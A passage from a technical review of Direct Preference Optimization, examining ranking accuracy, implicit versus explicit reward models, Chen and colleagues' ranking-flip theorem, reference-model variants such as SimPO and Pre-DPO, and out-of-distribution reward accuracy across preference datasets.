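Ranking answers by the trained model's probability therefore ranks them by the implicit reward plus a term for the answer's probability under the reference model. If the reference model gives the rejected answer a much higher probability, this sum can rank the two answers wrongly even when the implicit reward ranks them correctly, as with the question about the sky.

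A model can also rank the preferred answer higher while its implicit reward favors the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −35 and the rejected one −42, and training changes these to −36 and −41. The preferred answer is still far more likely, so the pair counts as a success in ranking accuracy. But at β = 0.1, the preferred answer's implicit reward is −0.1, while the rejected answer's is +0.1.

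Meng and colleagues took the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ordered correctly and compared the two answers' average log-likelihood per token. In almost half of these pairs, the preferred answer had the lower average. Because the averages are normalised for length, the tendency of longer answers to have lower total log-likelihood cannot explain the disagreement between reward and likelihood.

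Chen and colleagues study ranking accuracy because users receive the model's own answers and because many preference-learning methods aim to raise it. They don't propose it as a measure of model quality, and their experiments show why. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its answers. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose together with the win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the reference model's. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still decreasing.

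Reward accuracy is a better test of a utility estimate than ranking accuracy. "Paris" and "That would be the city of Paris" are about equally useful answers to someone who asks for the capital of France, but a language model will give the first a much higher probability. A utility estimate should ignore most of that difference. Dividing by the reference model's probability is meant to remove it, leaving what preference training added. A ranking accuracy of 54% doesn't show how well this works on real answers, so reward accuracy has to be measured separately.

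### Newer models

Later results are patchy but broadly similar. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, trained versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with DPO and tested them on RM-Bench, which varies the answers' style separately from their quality. The preferred answer has the better style in easy pairs, the same style as the other answer in normal pairs, and the worse style in hard pairs.

| Pairs | DPO-trained models | A model that follows style alone |
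|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90–92% | 100% |
| Normal | 55–59% | 50% |
| Hard | 13–19% | 0% |
| Average | 53–56% | 50% |

The DPO models score close to the hypothetical comparison in the last column. They make strong, consistent choices that mostly follow style, so their average in the mid-fifties doesn't mean they are unsure about most pairs.

On UltraFeedback pairs similar to the training data, the same models scored between 65% and 82%, well above what Chen and colleagues saw on most datasets. This result is hard to interpret because Deng and colleagues define ranking accuracy using the model's own probabilities but elsewhere describe it as the accuracy of the implicit reward. The examples above show that the two can differ a lot.

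Haldar and colleagues avoid this doubt by ranking fixed answers by their length-normalised likelihood under the trained model. In October 2026 they reported results for Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Five language models each wrote an answer to every UltraFeedback prompt, and an explicit reward model scored the answers to set the target order. The researchers kept only the prompts where these scores were clearly separated, which should make the task easier.

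The smallest Qwen model ordered just 51.6% of pairs correctly before preference training. Ordinary DPO raised its Spearman correlation with the target order from 0.03 to 0.10. A perfect match would score 1, and guessing would score about 0. Other training objectives in the same experiments that reached about 0.10 ordered roughly 54% of pairs correctly. DPO raised a second model's correlation from −0.04 to 0.04 and a third's from 0.44 to 0.45. The new objectives that the researchers propose did better, with up to 56.7% of pairs correct for the smallest model, but the starting models differed from each other by much more than DPO improved any of them.

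## Why does DPO leave the reference model's ranking errors uncorrected?

The DPO loss measures only how far training has moved the odds between two answers from the reference model's odds. If the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer, the loss can therefore fall a long way while the trained model still favours that answer. Chen and colleagues expressed this as an exact condition in 2024, and attributed the gap between measured and ideal ranking accuracy to it.

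### The loss at which a ranking flips

Let c be the reference model's lead for the rejected answer, and d the trained model's lead for the preferred one:

c = log(π_ref(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x))

d = log(π_θ(y⁺ | x)/π_θ(y⁻ | x))

Both are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, so a lead of 1 nat makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely as the other. Training starts at d = −c, and the model ranks the pair correctly once d reaches zero. Regrouping the four log-probabilities in the DPO loss gives

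DPO loss = −log σ(β(d + c))

Chen and colleagues' theorem is that the model ranks the pair correctly if and only if

DPO loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

Because −log σ(t) strictly decreases in t, the inequality holds exactly when β(d + c) ≥ βc. Since β is positive, this is equivalent to d ≥ 0.

If β = 0.1 and the reference model's log-odds are c = 10 nats in favour of the rejected answer, the loss starts at 0.693, as it does for every pair, and has to fall to 0.313 before the ranking flips. If training stops at a loss of 0.5, the reward margin is 0.43, so the implicit reward orders the pair correctly. But the log-odds have moved by only 4.3 of the required 10 nats, and the remaining 5.7 nats make the rejected answer about 290 times as likely as the preferred one.

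| c (nats) | Rejected answer's initial advantage | Loss needed at β = 0.1 | Preference probability this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times as likely | 0.644 | 52% |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 0.313 | 73% |
| 20 | 490 million times | 0.127 | 88% |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ times | 0.0067 | 99.3% |

The pair for the blue sky question had c = 7, which gives a threshold of 0.40. Its loss after training was 0.47, so it was close to flipping.

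The same condition also means that the policy can rank a pair correctly when its implicit reward ranks it wrongly. If the reference model favours the preferred answer by 10 nats, the policy's ranking stays correct until the loss rises above 1.31, but the implicit reward is wrong once the loss exceeds 0.693.

The theorem is only algebra and does not show that training can't reach these losses, but the gradient gives one reason why it might not. As *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes, every pair starts with the same gradient weight, ½ (ignoring the constant factor β), so pairs that the reference model ranks very wrongly get no extra weight. When the ranking flips, the weight is 0.27 for c = 10 but 0.0067 for c = 50, about 1/75 of its starting value. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this weakening before the ranking is corrected "premature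 satisfaction".

### Few rankings flip during training

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds for each. They tracked how the models ranked the responses in 1,000 pairs from the training data, so the test did not require the models to generalise.

In the Pythia run presented in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference model's wrong rankings by the time the validation loss reached its minimum. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the model was already overfitting. Meanwhile, the loss kept falling, mostly because the margins of correctly ranked pairs kept growing. In all three models, the pairs ranked correctly after training tended to be ones the reference model had already ranked correctly.

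Some of the uncorrected errors are very large. In one pair, a user asking about VPN services says they will check a review site. The preferred answer is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected answer is "You're welcome." The Pythia reference model gives the short answer a log-probability 458 nats higher. This gap is reasonable as an estimate of probability, because any particular paragraph is far less likely than a stock phrase. Chen and colleagues found that the hard pairs were generally much longer than the easy ones.

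The theorem does not fully explain this pair, however. The pair's average loss over the three seeds was 3.05, far above the starting value of 0.693, so in at least one run the implicit reward, like the reference model, favoured the wrong answer. Two other pairs, with reference errors of 423 and 419 nats, had average losses of 2.2 and 0.95. On each of these pairs, training moved at least one model in the wrong direction, so stopping too early is not the full explanation.

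### How much of this is intended?

DPO inherits RLHF's penalty for moving away from the reference model, so even an ideally trained model keeps some of the reference model's ranking errors. For example, if 60% of annotators prefer one answer and β = 0.1, ideal training shifts the log-odds toward that answer by only ln(0.6/0.4)/0.1 = 4.05 nats. If the reference model favoured the rejected answer by c = 10 nats, the trained model still favours it by 5.95 nats.

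Flipping this pair would make the implicit reward less accurate. At c = 10, a correct ranking requires a reward margin of at least 1, which implies that at least 73% of raters prefer the answer, when only 60% do. At c = 50, the implied preference is at least 99.3%. Leaving such rankings uncorrected therefore gives a better utility estimate unless the raters are that close to unanimous.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interpret the same facts differently in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if the optimal RLHF model ranks every pair correctly. Otherwise, they say, RLHF reaches a finite compromise, while DPO keeps raising the preferred answer's odds without limit.

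If each pair has a single, fixed verdict, DPO pushes the two answers' probabilities apart without limit, but it does this for every pair, including those the reference model ranks correctly. If the data contain the true vote shares, DPO's loss has a finite minimum at the same point as RLHF's optimum, whichever answer the model favours at that point. The difference between the methods therefore comes from treating one verdict as certain, not from the reference model's errors. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the substitution in DPO's derivation is valid either way, and that an RLHF optimum favouring the rejected answer is the correct trade-off for that objective.

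Their measurements still help estimate how many ranking errors the penalty preserves. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, they calculated that the ideal model would rank 45.5% of pairs wrongly. That figure is probably too high, because it relies on an average reward correction of 0.20 nats. At this β, the correction corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02, which would mean an almost even split among judges if rewards were in log-odds. The scores probably came from a reward model that uses different units.

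The reference model's log-odds between the two answers in a pair had a standard deviation of 47 nats, which does not depend on β. Suppose these log-odds follow a normal distribution and 75% of raters prefer the better answer in every pair. With β = 0.1, the ideal model would then shift each pair's log-odds by 11 nats toward the better answer, enough to correct only about a fifth of the wrong rankings. With β = 0.01, it would shift them by 110 nats and correct about 98%.

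So the penalty alone could explain most of the unflipped pairs at β = 0.1, but almost none at β = 0.01. Chen and colleagues chose Pythia's β by searching between 0.01 and 10, so it is unclear how far Pythia's result falls short of DPO's optimum. Zephyr is a clearer case. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu et al., 2025) adopted Zephyr's official training settings with β = 0.01. If Zephyr-7B-DPO used that value too, the optimal policy should have corrected nearly all of the reference model's ranking errors, but DPO barely changed the model's ranking accuracy.

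### Why training falls short of the optimum

Liu and colleagues' settings for Zephyr's base model use a single pass over the data and a small learning rate. It is hard to shift the log-odds of a long answer by 110 nats in that time, particularly because the same parameters determine the probabilities of every other answer.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example of how such coupling can go wrong. Three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has one adjustable parameter, θ, and the answers' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, respectively. Raising the first answer's probability therefore always lowers the probability of the second, which is the best answer.

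When 50 of the 60 comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises θ to 0.40 because the first answer is better than the third. The probabilities become 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, so the best answer, the second, is the least likely. With ten comparisons of each kind, θ falls to −0.43 and the best answer's probability is 0.48. The reported values match a reference model that gives all three answers equal probability, so in the unbalanced case the implicit reward also ranks the answers in the wrong order. Real language models are far more flexible than this model, but they can't adjust each answer's probability independently either.

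Unreliable labels are another reason not to count every unflipped pair as a failure. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) cites human agreement of only 59–68% for UltraFeedback. It also reports that removing pairs whose labels disagreed with an independent reward model improved DPO results on almost all benchmarks, for both Llama and Qwen models.

Liu and colleagues tested directly whether giving difficult pairs more weight would help. They multiplied each pair's loss by a factor that depends on p, the preference probability that the implicit reward gives to the correct choice. Giving more weight to pairs with a low p made the trained model worse than ordinary DPO, while giving them less weight made it better, even though the reduction in weight was mild. By the formula in their paper, it reduces the gradient by 7% at p = 50% and by 39% at p = 1%.

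AlpacaEval 2 measures quality by having GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed set of reference answers. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, rose from 48.2% to 54.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 20.6% to 22.5% for a Mistral model.

The implicit reward is zero for every answer before training, so it cannot have misranked the difficult pairs at that point, contrary to Liu and colleagues' description. Their weights depend on the reward margin during training, so they do not single out pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. The experiment does suggest that giving more weight to pairs that training fails to fit does more harm than good, perhaps because many of those pairs have bad labels.

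*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) targets ranking errors more precisely by adding a penalty to a pair only while the trained model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. The penalty applies to the answer the reference model produces by always picking the most likely next token.

### Weakening the reference term

If the reference model's log-odds keep a ranking in place, one remedy is to give them less influence. Chen and colleagues multiplied them by a factor γ:

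loss = −log σ(β(d + γc))

Ordinary DPO has γ = 1, and at γ = 0 the reference model disappears from the loss. For the pair with c = 10 and β = 0.1, this changes both the starting point and the threshold:

| γ | Loss at the start | Gradient weight at the start | Loss at which the ranking flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

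The model has to move the log-odds by 10 nats in every row, but a smaller γ gives it a larger gradient and also changes the optimum. With 60% of raters in favour, the optimal model has d = 4.05 − 10γ, so it ranks the pair correctly if γ is below about 0.4.

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with nine values of γ from 0 to 2 and measured ranking accuracy and win rate. When γ was 1.25 or more, the two measures moved in the same direction. Among models whose weights had moved further from the reference model, higher ranking accuracy went with a lower win rate. The same pattern appeared late in ordinary DPO training.

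The researchers speculate that widening the margins too far damages the model's ability to write good text, which it acquired mainly in pretraining. Ranking two given answers correctly gives little information about the many other answers a model might produce. DPO also often lowers the probabilities of both answers in a pair.

Newer results also show that a model can get better at ranking answers without writing better ones. In experiments by Haldar and colleagues, every method that trained on ranked answers improved how the models ranked them. But one of these methods, which extends DPO from pairs to full rankings, produced a Llama 8B model that won only 48.6% of comparisons with its starting model. Ranking and win rate agreed better for some of the researchers' proposed objectives, which had the strongest win rates and competitive rankings.

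Changing γ also makes the usual log-ratio the wrong measure of implicit reward, because training now fits β log π_θ − γβ log π_ref. Suppose γ = 0, β = 0.1 and 60% of raters prefer the first answer. At the optimum, the usual implicit reward would imply an 80% preference for the first answer if the reference model had favoured the second by 10 nats. If the reference model had favoured the first by 10 nats, the implied preference would be 36%, which wrongly ranks the second answer higher.

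Yang and colleagues keep the reference term and offset it with a margin that the preferred answer has to exceed. On AlpacaEval 2, their method had a length-controlled win rate of 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the figures were 32.6% and 28.9%.

The gap was much larger when they deliberately made the reference model worse by first training it on rejected answers from 20–40% of the data. DPO then scored 15–17% on AlpacaEval 2, while their method scored 24–28%. But training also started from this weakened model, so DPO had a worse starting point as well as a worse reference.

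Yang and colleagues also tested a simpler fix, setting the reference log-odds to zero whenever they favoured the rejected answer, which removes the obstacle in Chen and colleagues' theorem. This gave a win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for their own method under the same, newer judge. The benefit of the added margin therefore seems to come from more than removing the reference model's errors.

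### Removing the reference model

*SimPO* proposed the best-known objective without a reference model in 2024. Its reward is the average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, and the loss requires the preferred answer to win by a fixed target margin m:

SimPO loss = −log σ((β/|y⁺|) log π_θ(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π_θ(y⁻ | x) − m)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. A higher reward now always means a higher length-normalised likelihood. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that this is often not the case in DPO. A higher reward still doesn't guarantee that the whole answer is more probable, because a long answer can have a higher length-normalised likelihood than a short one and yet be much less likely overall.

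The 2024 experiments compared length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | Before training | DPO | SimPO | SimPO without length normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 8.4% | 15.1% | 21.5% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 17.1% | 26.8% | 32.1% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 6.2% | 18.2% | 22.0% | not tested |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 26.0% | 40.3% | 44.7% | not tested |

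SimPO beat DPO in all four settings, but removing the reference model can't be the whole reason. Without length normalisation, SimPO did worse than DPO and produced long, repetitive text. DPO is partly protected against this because dividing by the reference model's probability cancels some of the effect of length.

SimPO's reward was also more accurate than DPO's implicit reward on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Here too, higher accuracy did not always mean better responses, since raising the target margin kept increasing reward accuracy while the win rate first rose and then fell.

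Later comparisons found smaller or less consistent advantages for SimPO. Liu and colleagues found that it beat DPO by 5.5 points on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but by only 0.9 on the Mistral base model. In Yang and colleagues' tests of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO led by 0.8 points with length control and trailed by 1.1 without it. Differences this small may be noise. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), which compared many DPO variants mainly on school mathematics problems, found that repeated runs of one algorithm could have a standard deviation of 2 points and that the algorithms' ranking changed with model size.

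Length normalisation can also be combined with a reference model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trains a small OLMo 2 model with this combination, citing earlier evidence that the normalised DPO loss works better than the original and reduces length bias. Chen and colleagues' theorem still applies to the normalised loss if c is the difference between the reference model's *average* log-probabilities, so misrankings due only to length no longer make the correct ranking harder to learn.

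### Replacing or refreshing the reference model

Chen and colleagues recommend stronger reference models, since a reference model that ranks a pair correctly leaves no error to undo. Training can start from a different model. If the reference model favours the preferred answer by 5 nats and the starting model favours the rejected one by 10, the initial implicit reward margin at β = 0.1 is −1.5. This gives the pair an initial gradient weight of 0.82, compared with 0.50 when the two models are the same.

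*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tested stronger reference models, with mixed results. A model based on Mistral-7B did best with the instruction-tuned Mistral v0.2 as its reference. Tülu-2-7B did best with the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but didn't improve with Mistral v0.2. A stronger reference apparently helps only if it suits the model being trained. With a suitable reference, the best β was also larger than the 0.01 or 0.02 that worked best when each model was its own reference.

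*Pre-DPO* (2025) obtains a suitable reference model by training once, then uses it as the reference for a second run on the same data. If the second run starts from the original model, the pairs whose margins grew most in the first run start with the most negative margins, and so get the largest gradient weights. Pairs that the first run moved in the wrong direction get weights below ½. This emphasises pairs that the model has proved able to learn, much as Liu and colleagues' weighting does.

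Another approach, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls dynamic-reference DPO, updates the reference model during training. Each update resets every margin to zero and every gradient weight to ½, so log-odds that had almost stopped changing start to change again. If 60% of labels favor one response and β = 0.1, each round trained to its optimum moves the log-odds by 4.05 nats, so three rounds are enough to correct an error of 10 nats.

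However, a single round with β = 0.033 would have the same optimum. Refreshing the reference model makes that optimum easier to reach, but it also weakens the constraint to stay close to the original model and changes the scale of the implicit reward. If the reward is measured against the original reference model with β still at 0.1, the margin after three rounds is 1.22 instead of 0.405, which implies that 77% of raters prefer an answer that only 60% chose.

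## Which reward is more accurate out of distribution when both learn from the same data?

The explicit reward model is usually more accurate than DPO's implicit reward on chat, question answering and summaries from an unfamiliar source. Its lead averaged about 3 percentage points in experiments by Lin and colleagues (2024). The evidence conflicts on mathematics and code. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model was well ahead on these subjects in one set of experiments and well behind in another, by Razin and colleagues (2025, revised 2026).

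Both groups trained the two rewards on the same pairs, starting from the same language models.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Lin and colleagues classify distribution shifts by which part of the example changes. In a prompt shift, the test prompts come from a different source than the training prompts. In a response shift, the prompts come from the same source but a different model writes the answers. RLHF also causes a response shift, because the language model's answers change during training.

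Razin and colleagues instead classify shifts by what changes in the text. A token-level shift changes the wording of answers but keeps their meaning, while a domain shift changes the subject matter. The two classifications overlap. Paraphrasing an answer is a response shift, but so is replacing it with a stronger model's answer that makes a different argument. Moving from chat to mathematics changes both prompts and answers.

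Switching datasets often changes the judges. A reward that had learned GPT-4's preferences perfectly from UltraFeedback would still lose accuracy on HH-RLHF wherever the human raters disagree with GPT-4, so low accuracy on a new dataset does not always mean that a reward failed to generalise. The same disagreement affects both rewards, which makes the difference between their accuracies more informative than either accuracy alone.

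### Training on one dataset and testing on five others

Lin and colleagues used six preference datasets. Besides UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, these were:

- Arena, in which users of the Chatbot Arena website compared replies from two models
- Nectar, in which GPT-4 judged answers from several language models
- WebGPT, with human judgements of answers to questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum
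- Summarisation, with human judgements of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts

They trained on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or Arena, then measured reward accuracy on held-out pairs from that dataset and on the other five. The starting models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. The results are averages over three random seeds, in percent:

| Model | Training set | In distribution: explicit | In distribution: implicit | Out of distribution: explicit | Out of distribution: implicit | Explicit lead out of distribution |
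|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 75.3 | 74.6 | 62.2 | 59.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 64.1 | 59.7 | 4.4 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 | 3.6 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 79.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 64.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7 | 75.3 | 68.3 | 66.3 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 67.7 | 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 78.8 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 | 2.0 |
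| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 63.2 | 4.9 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6 | 81.7 | 69.2 | 66.4 | 2.8 |
| Average | | 76.6 | 76.7 | 66.3 | 63.5 | 2.8 |

In distribution, the two rewards have nearly equal average accuracy, although either can be a few points ahead in a particular row. Out of distribution, the explicit model is more accurate in all nine rows, including three where the implicit reward was more than 2 points better in distribution. Only the explicit model's lead for Gemma-7B trained on Arena is clearly within the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 3.1 points for the explicit model.

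The change of dataset affects accuracy much more than the choice of reward does. Accuracy falls by an average of 10 points for the explicit model and 13 for the implicit reward.

Lin and colleagues also report that the explicit model won in 52.4% of experiments in distribution and 95.2% out of distribution. These percentages match 11 and 20 wins out of 21. Three models, three training sets and three seeds should give 27 comparisons, so the count may leave out some runs.

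### Results on individual test sets

The explicit model's advantage is less regular on single test sets. This table gives the accuracy of the explicit and then the implicit reward for Gemma-2B, with in-distribution results in brackets:

| Training set | Arena | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Nectar | WebGPT | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | (74.1 / 72.9) | 54.2 / 52.4 | 66.2 / 67.0 | 67.8 / 68.8 | 59.1 / 58.6 | 58.7 / 55.2 |
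| HH-RLHF | 67.4 / 62.6 | (70.4 / 70.8) | 63.9 / 60.1 | 68.9 / 64.0 | 59.5 / 59.6 | 55.2 / 56.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 74.4 / 71.1 | 58.0 / 56.8 | (77.7 / 74.2) | 69.7 / 65.4 | 62.2 / 57.3 | 62.5 / 60.6 |

The explicit model is more accurate in 11 of the 15 out-of-distribution comparisons, or 73%. The 95% figure must therefore refer to averages over several test sets, where occasional losses cancel out. The implicit reward is more accurate in the other four comparisons, all by small margins. In two of these, it was trained on Arena and leads by about a point on UltraFeedback and on Nectar. Lin and colleagues note that Arena and Nectar are both chat datasets, and that the implicit reward does much worse on Nectar after training on HH-RLHF.

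When each row is averaged, the explicit reward leads by 0.8, 2.4 and 3.1 points, compared with 3.0, 4.4 and 3.6 in the first table. These differences are too large to be rounding errors, so the two tables probably use different runs. The exact size of the advantage for this model is therefore unreliable.

Data from a new source can still resemble the training data. The explicit model trained on UltraFeedback scores 74.4% on Arena, about the same as the one trained on Arena. Nectar takes some of its prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, yet the explicit model's leads on Nectar after training on those two datasets are among its largest, at 5.0 and 4.3 points. The difference on Nectar may therefore come more from new answers than from new prompts.

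Training data can also matter more than the type of reward. On Summarisation, the implicit reward trained on UltraFeedback is more accurate than the explicit reward models trained on Arena and on HH-RLHF.

### Where is the seven-point gap?

The abstract of the 2024 paper reports that the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most. The average agrees with the 2.8 points in the first table, but none of the results so far includes a gap of 7. The largest average lead is 4.9 points, for Mistral-7B trained on HH-RLHF, and the largest lead on a single test set is 5.0 points, for Gemma-2B trained on HH-RLHF and tested on Nectar.

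The closest match to the maximum loss of 7 points is a 6.9-point gap between the overall scores of two Gemma-2B rewards on a separate benchmark, RewardBench. The maximum might also come from an individual seed, a test set for one of the larger models, or the controlled experiments described next, whose results appear only in a bar chart. The 7-point loss is best treated as an extreme of unknown source, since the typical loss was less than half as large.

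### Changing the prompts or the answers separately

In the main experiment, prompts, answers and judges all changed together. Lin and colleagues therefore ran two controlled tests with Gemma-2B.

To create a prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The same group of labellers judged all the summaries, so a change of judges can't explain the result. To create a response shift, they trained on UltraFeedback and kept its validation prompts, but generated new answers with two versions of Llama-3-8B: the ordinary instruction-tuned model and one also trained with iterative DPO. GPT-4 then judged the new answers under the same protocol as the original ones.

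The explicit model was more accurate in both tests. The response shift test better isolates one kind of shift, because only the source of the answers changes. In the prompt shift test, the answers change along with the prompts, because a summary of a news article differs from a summary of a Reddit post.

Neither test separates changes in wording from changes in content. Llama-3-8B may phrase an explanation differently from the models in UltraFeedback, but it may also give a better explanation or make different mistakes. The news test is a modest domain shift, and the explicit model's success there is some evidence that its advantage isn't limited to changes in wording.

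### RewardBench after three kinds of training

RewardBench is a collection of preference pairs for testing reward models. Lin and colleagues ran their Gemma-2B rewards on its four categories, of which "reasoning" covers mathematics and code. Each cell gives the explicit and then the implicit accuracy:

| Training set | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
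| Arena | 89.6 / 95.8 | 35.9 / 37.5 | 37.7 / 33.3 | 62.0 / 73.6 | 56.3 / 60.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 89.3 / 65.6 | 40.4 / 47.7 | 74.1 / 68.2 | 70.3 / 65.0 | 68.5 / 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 95.8 / 93.8 | 46.6 / 39.1 | 52.4 / 50.5 | 83.0 / 71.7 | 69.4 / 63.8 |

The explicit reward model is more accurate on average than the implicit reward after training on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, but less accurate after training on Arena. Its 6.9-point lead after HH-RLHF comes mostly from easy chat, where it is 24 points ahead. Across the other three categories, it leads by an average of only 1.3 points.

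Lin and colleagues suggest that the implicit reward does well after training on Arena because two of the four test categories are chat. That fits its lead on easy chat, but its largest lead, 11.6 points, is on reasoning. They acknowledge that their experiments don't explain the reasoning results, since none of their in-distribution tests measures reasoning.

Both rewards score below 50% on hard chat whatever the training data, so they prefer the wrong answer more often than the right one. It therefore matters little in practice which is more accurate there.

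### Separating wording from subject matter

Razin and colleagues tested a theory that the implicit reward depends more on an answer's exact wording than the explicit reward does. They used six instruction-tuned models: Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. With three seeds per model, they compared the two rewards 18 times on each test set.

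For the chat experiment, they trained on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They used GPT-4.1 to make three altered copies of a 200-pair UltraFeedback test set, one with the answers paraphrased, one with them translated into French, and one with them translated into Spanish. They left the prompts unchanged. A manual check found that 39 of 40 paraphrases preserved the meaning, and an automated check flagged only 9 of 400 as doubtful, so bad paraphrases are unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy.

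The domain shift consisted of the mathematics and code parts of RewardBench and a separate mathematics dataset, RewardMATH. In a second experiment, the researchers trained on 1,000 RewardMATH pairs instead. They then counted RewardBench's mathematics as a token-level shift, and chat and code as domain shifts. The average accuracies were:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
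| UltraFeedback | In distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | In distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in all 18 comparisons on the original UltraFeedback test set, all 18 on the paraphrases, 13 on the French answers and 16 on the Spanish ones. After training on RewardMATH, it was also more accurate in every comparison under token-level shift, where the implicit reward was little better than guessing.

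Whether this makes the implicit reward less robust to new wording depends on the experiment. After mathematics training, the two rewards start equally accurate, and only the implicit reward's accuracy collapses when the wording changes. In the chat experiment, the explicit model loses 8.7 points of accuracy under token-level shift and the implicit reward loses 4.4, so the explicit model's lead shrinks from 10.6 to 6.3 points. On paraphrases alone, both rewards lose about 6.5 points. The chat results therefore show that the explicit model is more accurate on reworded answers, but they don't show that it loses less accuracy from rewording.

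Razin and colleagues argue that the gap on the original test set is large because this data resembles a token-level shift, with answers structured like the training answers but worded differently. That is plausible, but Lin and colleagues found no average gap on in-distribution data, so the implicit reward can't always be weaker there.

The mathematics result tests a much looser form of token-level shift than paraphrasing the same answer does, because RewardBench and RewardMATH contain different problems and solutions. The explicit model's 98.8% accuracy is also remarkably high for a model of this size trained on 1,000 pairs, and it is higher than the model's accuracy on familiar data. The preferred solutions in the two datasets may share a feature of style or format that the explicit model can use without evaluating the mathematics.

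### What the domain-shift averages conceal

The separate test sets give a less tidy result than the averages. All figures are percentages:

| Test set | Trained on UltraFeedback: explicit | Trained on UltraFeedback: implicit | Trained on RewardMATH: explicit | Trained on RewardMATH: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
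| French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on chat data, the implicit reward scores 22 points higher than the explicit reward on RewardBench's math set and 8 points higher on its code set, but the two tie on RewardMATH. Most of the implicit reward's 10-point advantage under domain shift therefore comes from RewardBench's math set.

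This result probably does not reflect an ability to judge mathematics. The implicit reward's accuracy drops to 59% on RewardMATH, and training on mathematics, which should help, lowers its accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics from 73.7% to 51.5%. More likely, the preferred and rejected solutions differ in some way that chat training happens to reward, such as length or style.

The near-tie after RewardMATH training is also an average of differing results. On the four chat test sets, both rewards score slightly below chance, and the explicit model leads by 1 to 3 points. On code, the implicit reward leads by 14 points. Code is the only domain-shift test on which the implicit reward wins after both kinds of training.

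Each test set has only 200 pairs, so an accuracy of 65% for one model has a margin of error of about 7 points from the choice of pairs alone. Scoring both rewards on the same pairs and averaging over six models reduces this uncertainty somewhat, but the 3-point gap on French could easily be chance. The standard deviations in the paper measure variation between training seeds, so they don't include the error from the choice of pairs.

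The researchers repeated the experiments with the newer kind of explicit reward, which uses the probability of "Yes" as its score. After training on UltraFeedback, its accuracy was 71.4% in distribution, 66.6% under token-level shift and 61.6% under domain shift. These results are close to those with a linear layer, so the added layer does not explain why explicit reward models are weak on unfamiliar subjects.

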